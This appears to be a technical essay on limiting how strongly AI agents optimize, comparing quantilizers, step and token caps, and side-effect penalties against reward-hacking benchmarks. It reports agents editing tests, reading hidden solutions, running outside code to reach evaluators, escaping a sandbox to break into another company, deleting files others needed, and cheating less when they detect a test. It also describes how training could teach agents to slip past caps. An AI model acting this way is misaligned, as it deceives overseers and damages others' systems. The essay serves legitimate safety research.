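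A modest target can also lead to extreme behaviour if the agent tries to be as certain as possible of reaching it. An agent told to make a hundred paperclips might make them, then count them repeatedly, or disable its off switch in case someone interrupts the count. It might also delegate the task to a maximizer, which would be very good at reaching the target. MIRI's summary argues that a quantilizer is less prone to this. If the base policy starts an unrestricted helper agent once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ does so at most once in 100. *Embedded Agency* gives a reason for less confidence, which is that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds other agents. Both points can be true, because the agent would rarely build a successor, but nothing would limit any successor it did build.

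### Agents that aim for an acceptable range

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, drop the idea of a score to maximize. The user specifies several quantities and a set of acceptable totals, which they call an aspiration. In their shopping example, an agent has to buy ten oranges or apples, in any mix, for at most €1 each. If $o$, $a$ and $c$ are the numbers of oranges and apples and the total cost, the acceptable set is

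$$\{(o,a,c) : o,a \ge 0,\; c \le o+a = 10\}.$$

The agent first uses a model of its environment to calculate which totals it can achieve from each state. At every step it picks a candidate action by any rule the designer likes. If that action would take the expected totals outside the acceptable set, the agent chooses at random between it and other actions that bring the totals back, giving the candidate as much probability as possible. It then works out which totals it still needs and repeats the process. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals end up in the acceptable set whenever that is feasible, and that the computation grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions.

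Many plans satisfy an aspiration, so the designer can favor cautious ones. This is safer than picking at random, which works only if harmful ways of succeeding are rare. However, the method guarantees only the average outcome. An agent that buys 20 pieces of fruit half the time and none the other half still averages ten, so the designer has to rule out such plans through the safety criteria. The method also needs a complete model of a finite environment that never returns to an earlier state. It is designed for a planner and would be hard to apply to a language-model agent except in a small, well-understood task.

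### Whether language models hold a target

Many developers would simply state the target in the prompt. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether that works over many turns. They gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, tasks that each lasted 100 steps, with ten trials of each. In one task the model had to keep a randomly drifting quantity near a target, and in another it had to do this for two independent quantities at once. After every step the model was shown the current levels and its reward, which fell if a level was too high or too low.

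Both models mostly managed one quantity, but when given two they often pushed one far past its target. In one trial GPT-4o mini was 287 units above the target for the second quantity at step 28. It then added 15, 20 and 25 units in successive steps. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at a time and was 10,984 over. In another trial it kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps, then began to overshoot and finished 227 units over on one.

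Another task had no upper target, but each additional unit of a good was worth less than the one before, so an agent did better by dividing its ten units per step between two goods. In one trial Claude 3.5 Haiku divided them fairly evenly at first, then gave everything to one good from step 11. It ended with 1,076 units of that good and 154 of the other. A hint about balancing improved results considerably, but some trials with the hint still failed in this way.

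Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this behaviour to a runaway optimizer, but the models were lowering their own reward, so by the definition of optimization strength they were optimizing badly. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model increasingly imitates its own recent actions. That fits the trial where consumption rose by five units at a time, since the next number was easy to predict. They also suggest that models fall back on maximizing a single thing when confused. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations. The published examples are selected failures by two small, older models, with no overall failure rate reported.

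For a cap, the cause of the overshoots matters less than the fact that stating a target didn't prevent them. The models had met the target earlier in the same run. A harness that blocked additions to a quantity already above its target would have prevented these overshoots, whatever their cause.

### Penalties on side effects

A target covers only the quantities that someone thought to include. Penalties on side effects are meant to cover the rest. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) summarizes two approaches from reinforcement learning. One penalizes an agent for making states unreachable. In simple form, the agent maximizes

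$$\text{reward} - \beta \times (\text{share of reachable states that its action has cut off}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The other learns which changes are irreversible from the order in which things happen: recordings show whole vases before broken ones, never the reverse. For language-model agents, some recent tools work from outside the model. One, Progent, grants each tool call only the permissions it needs, and another, POLAR, blocks calls whose effects are hard to undo.

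Deleting the only copy of a database would incur a large penalty because the data could never be recovered. Editing a test file would incur almost none, because version control can restore it. These penalties apply to lasting damage, which reward hacking often doesn't cause. They can also discourage legitimate work that can't be undone, such as sending an invoice.

Side effects are common enough in current agents to justify such a limit. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 frontier models 201 office tasks in a simulated environment that recorded every unauthorized change an agent made. Agents caused this collateral damage in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 12.8% among runs that achieved the goal, so discarding the failed runs would have lowered it only slightly. Tasks with ambiguous instructions were the riskiest, but tasks with clear instructions but a structural trap still averaged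 8.4%.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) looks for the same pattern in coding agents, which it calls harmful success: an agent completes a harmless request but also deletes unrelated files, weakens access controls or corrupts data. A user who sees that the task is done may have no reason to look further. Such damage doesn't require strong optimization, and a quantilizer would reduce it only if the damage tended to come with lower scores.

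In both benchmarks, the designers can check for damage because they control the environment. *Task Success Is Not Enough* specifies what the user has authorized and compares it with what changed. To enforce the same limit, an office would have to write down what is authorized for its own files and accounts, and check each action before it took effect.

### Outcome limits compared with process limits

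The table compares several limits on the running example:

| Limit | Honest repairs | Test edits | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10 tool calls | Blocked | Allowed | A counter |
| Best of 12 attempts | 98.6% of tasks | 1.2% of tasks | A counter and a score |
| Quantilizer with $q=0.4$ | 99.75% of tasks | 0.25% of tasks | A score and many runs of the base policy |
| Reject scores in the base policy's top 0.1% | Allowed | Blocked | A score and many runs of the base policy |
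| Penalty for cutting off states | Allowed | Allowed | A model of what is reversible |

Limits that take the result into account do better here, but they require much more from the developer. A harness can count tool calls without any information about what the agent is doing. To limit outcomes, it needs a baseline for normal results and a way to predict an action's consequences before the action takes effect. For a test suite, a sandbox provides both. But a sandbox can't show that loosened safety thresholds will cause a blackout next winter, whereas a limit on steps at least stops the agent at a known point.

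Outcome limits also stay more consistent as models improve than limits on tokens or attempts, because newer systems achieve more each year with the same number of either. With a fixed, audited base policy, $q=0.1$ multiplies the risk of a single choice by at most ten, however quickly a newer system can find the top-ranked options. The drawback is that the agent can't do much that the old base policy never did, including things its users would welcome.

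Rejecting the most extreme scores shows that drawback most clearly. In the running example the rule works perfectly, because only dishonest attempts get full marks. On the easier task, 5% of attempts repair everything honestly and get the same top score as the test edits, so the rule would reject 50 honest repairs for every test edit it stops.

A proof of a long-open conjecture is about as extreme as a result can be. If the base policy would find one once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ would find one at most once in ten million. A limit on steps or tokens would allow the proof as long as the agent reached it within the budget. The reliability rule suggests when to relax an outcome limit. A program that checks formal proofs almost never accepts a wrong one, so the error $k$ is close to zero and the rule permits a very small $q$, provided that the agent can't alter the checker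 or the statement it has to prove. Business plans have no checker that reliable, so a limit loose enough to allow an exceptional plan would also allow one that merely scores well.

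## Whether any single measure tracks danger

A cap limits how strongly an agent optimizes, but the harm it does also depends on its task, instructions, access and training. For a harmful shortcut such as the test edit, the expected harm in one run is

$$P(\text{shortcut exists}) \times P(\text{agent takes it, if it exists}) \times \text{damage}.$$

Stronger search mainly makes an agent more likely to find an existing shortcut. A developer can reduce harm without making the agent optimize less, either by repairing the tests so that no shortcut exists or by keeping the agent away from anything valuable so that a shortcut does little damage.

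### Flawed scores and hard tasks

Shortcuts are common even in benchmarks built to measure agents. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks. Three frontier models were told to pass each task's checker without solving the task or seeing the checker's code, and they succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. This shows how often a shortcut exists, not how often an agent would take one in ordinary work. If an agent did take every one of these shortcuts, repairing nine in ten of the faulty checkers would cut its rate of cheating from 22% to about 2% without limiting the agent at all.

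Agents are more likely to take a shortcut when a task is hard to do honestly. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, five models played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle. They could cheat by reading a hidden solution or by exploiting a planted bug, such as one that let them put a large disk on a smaller one. The researchers made the games harder by allowing fewer guesses or adding disks or shuffles. Cheating rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games, though each combination had only ten runs. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) found the same tendency on 89 terminal and coding tasks.

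Task difficulty also confounds the link between effort and cheating. Agents use more tokens and steps on hard tasks, and they cheat more on them, so long runs could contain more cheating even if the extra effort didn't cause it. Counts from ordinary use have this problem, but experiments that vary effort on a fixed set of tasks avoid it.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an extreme case in which a configuration mistake had made a security task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

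### What clearer instructions change

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, all five models cheated less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and still less when it explicitly forbade hacking, but these instructions did not end the cheating. Threats had little effect, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated less when the prompt said that losing would get them replaced. In PropensityBench, by contrast, every kind of pressure increased the use of forbidden tools, perhaps because the permitted tool never worked.

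Roth and colleagues tested how specific an instruction has to be to keep an agent from opening the official solution and tests, which they left in a folder on its computer. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs. A general warning against unintended solutions lowered this to 15.9%, and an instruction to avoid solution and test files lowered it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them more often with the general warning (59.8%) than with no warning (47.7%), and it still opened them in 16.3% of runs when the prompt named the forbidden folder. In one run, GLM-5.2 executed the solution script and then reasoned that a ban on reading the folder might not cover running its files.

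Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because developers rarely know in advance which hack to forbid. A folder note explained what the files were for but didn't forbid opening them, so some of the access by agents that received no warning may have been out of curiosity.

Security tasks show a similar pattern. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 challenges under three prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under anti-cheating prompts. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure, which could do more damage.

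Instructions can also fail because an agent can't carry them out. In the boat race, Çağatan and Zhao told the version of Qwen3-235B without long reasoning to complete laps. Its average hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still below the 48.4 that the version trained to reason at length scored without being told the goal.

### A disputed chess test

The wording of a prompt can reverse a result while the model and task stay the same. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an earlier experiment in which GPT-6 Astra played chess against a strong program. The prompt described the game as a test of "your ability to play chess", and only a win counted. The agent could run a chess engine on the same computer. It did so in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answer.

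Hoang then linked the prompt to a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. The agent used the engine in none of five games and lost them all. With 95% confidence, five games rule out only rates of engine use above about 45%. Hoang next tried 41 versions of the prompt and tested the five most promising in ten new games each. The agent used the engine in one game of ten when "own reasoning" replaced "ability", in none with any of three short definitions, and in three with a definition that mentioned only knowledge.

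The original prompt didn't forbid the engine. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability, so the first result doesn't show that it knowingly broke a rule. Brendan Long, a commenter, replied that an experimenter can try wordings until one works, but a user has to know beforehand that the model will do what they intend. Hoang's point helps in deciding whether the model cheated knowingly, but Long's matters more for preventing harm, because a misunderstanding can do as much damage as a deliberate violation.

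echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, a second small test, found a much lower baseline rate. The same model, at medium effort and in a different setup, used the engine in three of ten games. With a 95-word agreement about honesty and integrity that didn't mention engines, it used the engine in none of ten. Hoang had used high effort, but the setups differ too much to tell whether effort explains the lower rate.

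### What the agent can reach

The same two tool calls can edit a test file or a payroll file, and the damage depends on which files the agent has permission to change. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to a cybersecurity test. Reading a leaked answer file would have served the same purpose and harmed nobody outside the test.

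Restricting access can also prevent hacks that a step limit can't. Across 160 runs that Roth and colleagues analysed, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run. A step limit at the end of that quarter would have allowed those hacks and interrupted nearly all the honest work. Removing the solution folder would have prevented all of those hacks.

Danger also depends on what an agent remembers. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, three models played series of ten Wordle games with memory of earlier games. They often needed several games to discover the hidden solution, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. A counter that resets with each game wouldn't distinguish the first game from a later one where the agent already knows the hack. Clearing the memory between games would at least make the agent find the hack again.

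### Newer models that cheat less

Early experiments supported the assumption that stronger agents are more dangerous. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on flawed rewards in four simulated environments, varying properties such as network size and training time. More capable agents often earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true one. Sometimes the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain level of capability. In a traffic simulation that rewarded high average speed, larger networks learned to hold self-driving cars on the on-ramp, which a developer who had tested only smaller networks would not have expected. Traffic on the highway moved faster, but the cars waiting to merge stayed stuck.

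News reports in December 2026, by contrast, suggested that the newest models cheat far less. The results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that covers reward hacking in 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the tests used 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

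| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Faisal |

OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorized transactions. Pogorelec (2026) reports that Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is better at finding software bugs but shows less sandbox-breaking behaviour.

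In these results, more capable models do not consistently cheat more often. AISI found no clear trend in either direction in its security tests, and concludes that training, including alignment training, has a large influence. The main results of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* also show no strong link. Across its 12 models, the correlation between how often a model cheated and how often it won honestly is 0.33, and it falls to 0.08 without Gemma 4 31B, the weakest player.

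Pan and colleagues' result can still hold, because they made agents more capable without correcting the reward, while developers of commercial models can change both at once. The falling rates also don't show that extra search is harmless for a particular model. GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts in the train puzzles at higher effort, with no change in its training.

Low cheating rates may partly reflect models' awareness of being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one test environment identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. On a separate set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated far less than Opus 5.5. But the author examined some of Fable 5.2's answers and found that it had misreported numbers, and it also exploited a flaw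 in an ordinary benchmark task. The author calls the work very tentative, but it is a reason not to assume that test results carry over to ordinary use.

The choice of benchmark also affects which model looks worst. Roth and colleagues ran four models on two other reward-hacking tests. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in one test, where the tasks were impossible to pass honestly, and on at most 2% in the other. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four in the tests with the solution folder but least often on the impossible tasks.

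Even a real fall in cheating doesn't guarantee a fall in harm, because a cheating rate counts a spreadsheet error the same as a break-in at another company. Gemini 4 Neon cheated about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, so given the same opportunities, Neon would do more expected harm only if each cheat did more than about eight times as much damage on average. AISI warns that more capable models may find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and more damaging.

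### The measures compared

The table applies the five tests given at the start to the main candidate measures. The last two columns are for the requirement that a measure rise with danger, and they give one counterexample in each direction.

| Measure | Available before harm? | Same meaning across models? | Hard to meet while dangerous? | Leaves useful work possible? | Low reading, high danger | High reading, low danger |
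|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | Yes | No | No | Loses hard problems | A model exploits a faulty checker without reasoning | A model gets lost in irrelevant details |
| Steps or tool calls | Yes | No | No | Loses long tasks | One call deletes the only copy of a database | An agent copies records between spreadsheets |
| Elapsed time | Yes | No | No | Loses slow tasks | A hundred agents attack a network for five minutes | An agent waits all night for a slow test suite |
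| Candidates compared | Yes, outside the model | No | No | Mostly | A model trained on the results of best-of-1,000 makes one attempt | A search tries a million proofs against a reliable checker |
| Planning horizon | No reliable method | Unclear | No | Loses long-term plans | An agent edits the tests at once | A model drafts a retirement plan for its user |
| KL divergence | Usually, for text | Mostly, with one fixed base policy | No | Loses rare good work | An agent cheats as often as a base policy that already cheats | An agent opens every reply with the same odd greeting |
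| Outcome extremity | Only if a sandbox predicts the result | Mostly, with one fixed baseline | Partly | Loses exceptional results | Wiping a database is common under the baseline | An agent proves an old conjecture |

Every measure gives low readings for some dangerous actions and high readings for some harmless ones, though these failures aren't equally serious. A careful audit of the base policy can remove many of the misleadingly low readings for divergence and extremity. A step counter can't distinguish deleting a database from opening a file, and an audit can't fix that, but it works in any environment, including those where nobody can predict the outcome.

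### Combining caps

Two caps protect better than one only if they miss different harmful actions. Suppose each cap misses 20% of them. If the misses are independent, only 4% of harmful actions get past both, but if both caps miss the same actions, 20% still do. Token and step limits miss nearly the same actions, since a quick hack such as editing a test uses few tokens and few steps. Adding a token limit to a step limit would therefore stop some honest work but hardly any additional test edits.

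One cap can also make another redundant. In the running example, a KL cap just loose enough for consistent honest repairs (0.92 nats) still allows many test edits. Capping every behaviour at 2.51 times its probability under the base policy, the kind of limit a quantilizer obeys, keeps test edits at or below 0.25%. It also keeps the KL divergence to at most about 0.92 nats, so adding the KL cap would rule out nothing more.

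A limit on candidates works better with a limit on feedback. If an agent gets 12 attempts with 50 test runs each, it can respond to 600 scored results while using only 12 candidates. Allowing five test runs per attempt reduces the scored results to 60. Neither limit counts alternatives the agent considers internally. Limiting feedback can also block legitimate work, since the agent may need many test runs to repair a large program.

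Perhaps the most useful pair is a step limit and a quantilizer. The quantilizer limits how much selection favours rare hacks, and the step limit ends a run that never produces a result to rank. But the two interact. Suppose 10% of honest repairs need more than 60 tool calls and 80% need more than 30, and an interrupted repair fixes nothing:

| Tool-call limit | Quantilizer setting | Fixes nothing | Honest repair | Test edit |
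|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $q=0.4$ | 0% | 99.75% | 0.25% |
| 60 | $q=0.4$ | 10.0% | 89.8% | 0.25% |
| 30 | $q=0.4$ | 79.8% | 20.0% | 0.25% |
| 30 | $q=0.08$ | 0% | 98.75% | 1.25% |

The limit of 60 calls reduces useful work by about ten percentage points. The limit of 30 makes the agent nearly useless at the same quantilizer setting. A developer could restore its success rate by selecting more strongly, as in the last row, but the agent would then edit the tests five times as often as before. The two caps therefore need to be tuned together, and whoever tightens one should check that nobody has loosened the other to compensate.

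The pair also fails if an attempt does damage before the quantilizer can rank it. Restrictions on access prevent some of these cases. Read-only access to the test files stops an agent from editing them however hard it searches, and legitimate repairs rarely need to change them. Other restrictions interfere more with legitimate work. Requiring a person to approve every payment would prevent some large losses, but it would also delay an agent whose job is to pay invoices.

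### Training against a cap

A cap that works on an existing agent may stop working if developers train the agent under it. Training rewards whatever raises the score within the limit, so the count becomes another target and Goodhart's law applies to it too.

Suppose training gives an agent a reward of 1 for full marks and subtracts 0.01 for each tool call. The task is easy enough that the agent can get full marks by repairing the code honestly, which takes 40 calls, or by editing the tests, which takes two. The honest repair earns 0.60 and the test edit earns 0.98, whereas both would earn 1 without the penalty. The developer added the penalty to discourage excessive search, but it makes training favour the hack.

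The agent could instead learn to put all 40 commands into one script, which would earn 0.99. The script would change the same files, but the harness would record only one call. This works only when the agent can foresee which commands it needs, but training on many similar repairs would teach it that. Using one script would also leave the harness fewer chances to stop a bad sequence halfway.

Limits on other counts have similar loopholes. An agent with a limited number of reasoning tokens could learn to write in a compressed shorthand, do more of the work internally or act more often. Under a limit on candidates, training can teach an agent to produce directly what it would otherwise have found by search. Under a KL cap, an agent can learn to use most of its permitted divergence on a hack that raises its reward. The agent need not intend to evade the cap, because ordinary training favours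 whatever earns more reward within the limit.

An agent might also learn to recognize when the cap applies. OpenAI warns that greater situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, could help future models get around oversight when companies use them internally. Similarly, an agent that often saw its remaining steps during training might hold back only when it sees a counter. This is a conjecture about caps, but Fable 5.2's response to a single line about benchmarks makes it worth testing.

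A developer can check what the training changed by measuring something the training didn't reward. If an agent used to need 40 calls to complete a harmful test task and now needs ten, it makes fewer calls but is no less able to do harm. The developer could also remove the cap in a sandbox, or change the unit from calls to individual commands, and see whether the old behaviour returns.

Another option is to enforce the cap only when the agent is in use, not during training. Training then doesn't push the agent to adapt to the count, but it also doesn't teach the agent to finish within the cap. The token cap in the program-repair experiment by Nabi and colleagues, for example, prevented many successes. Training under the cap might recover some of them, but the developer would then have to test again whether the cap still limits harm.
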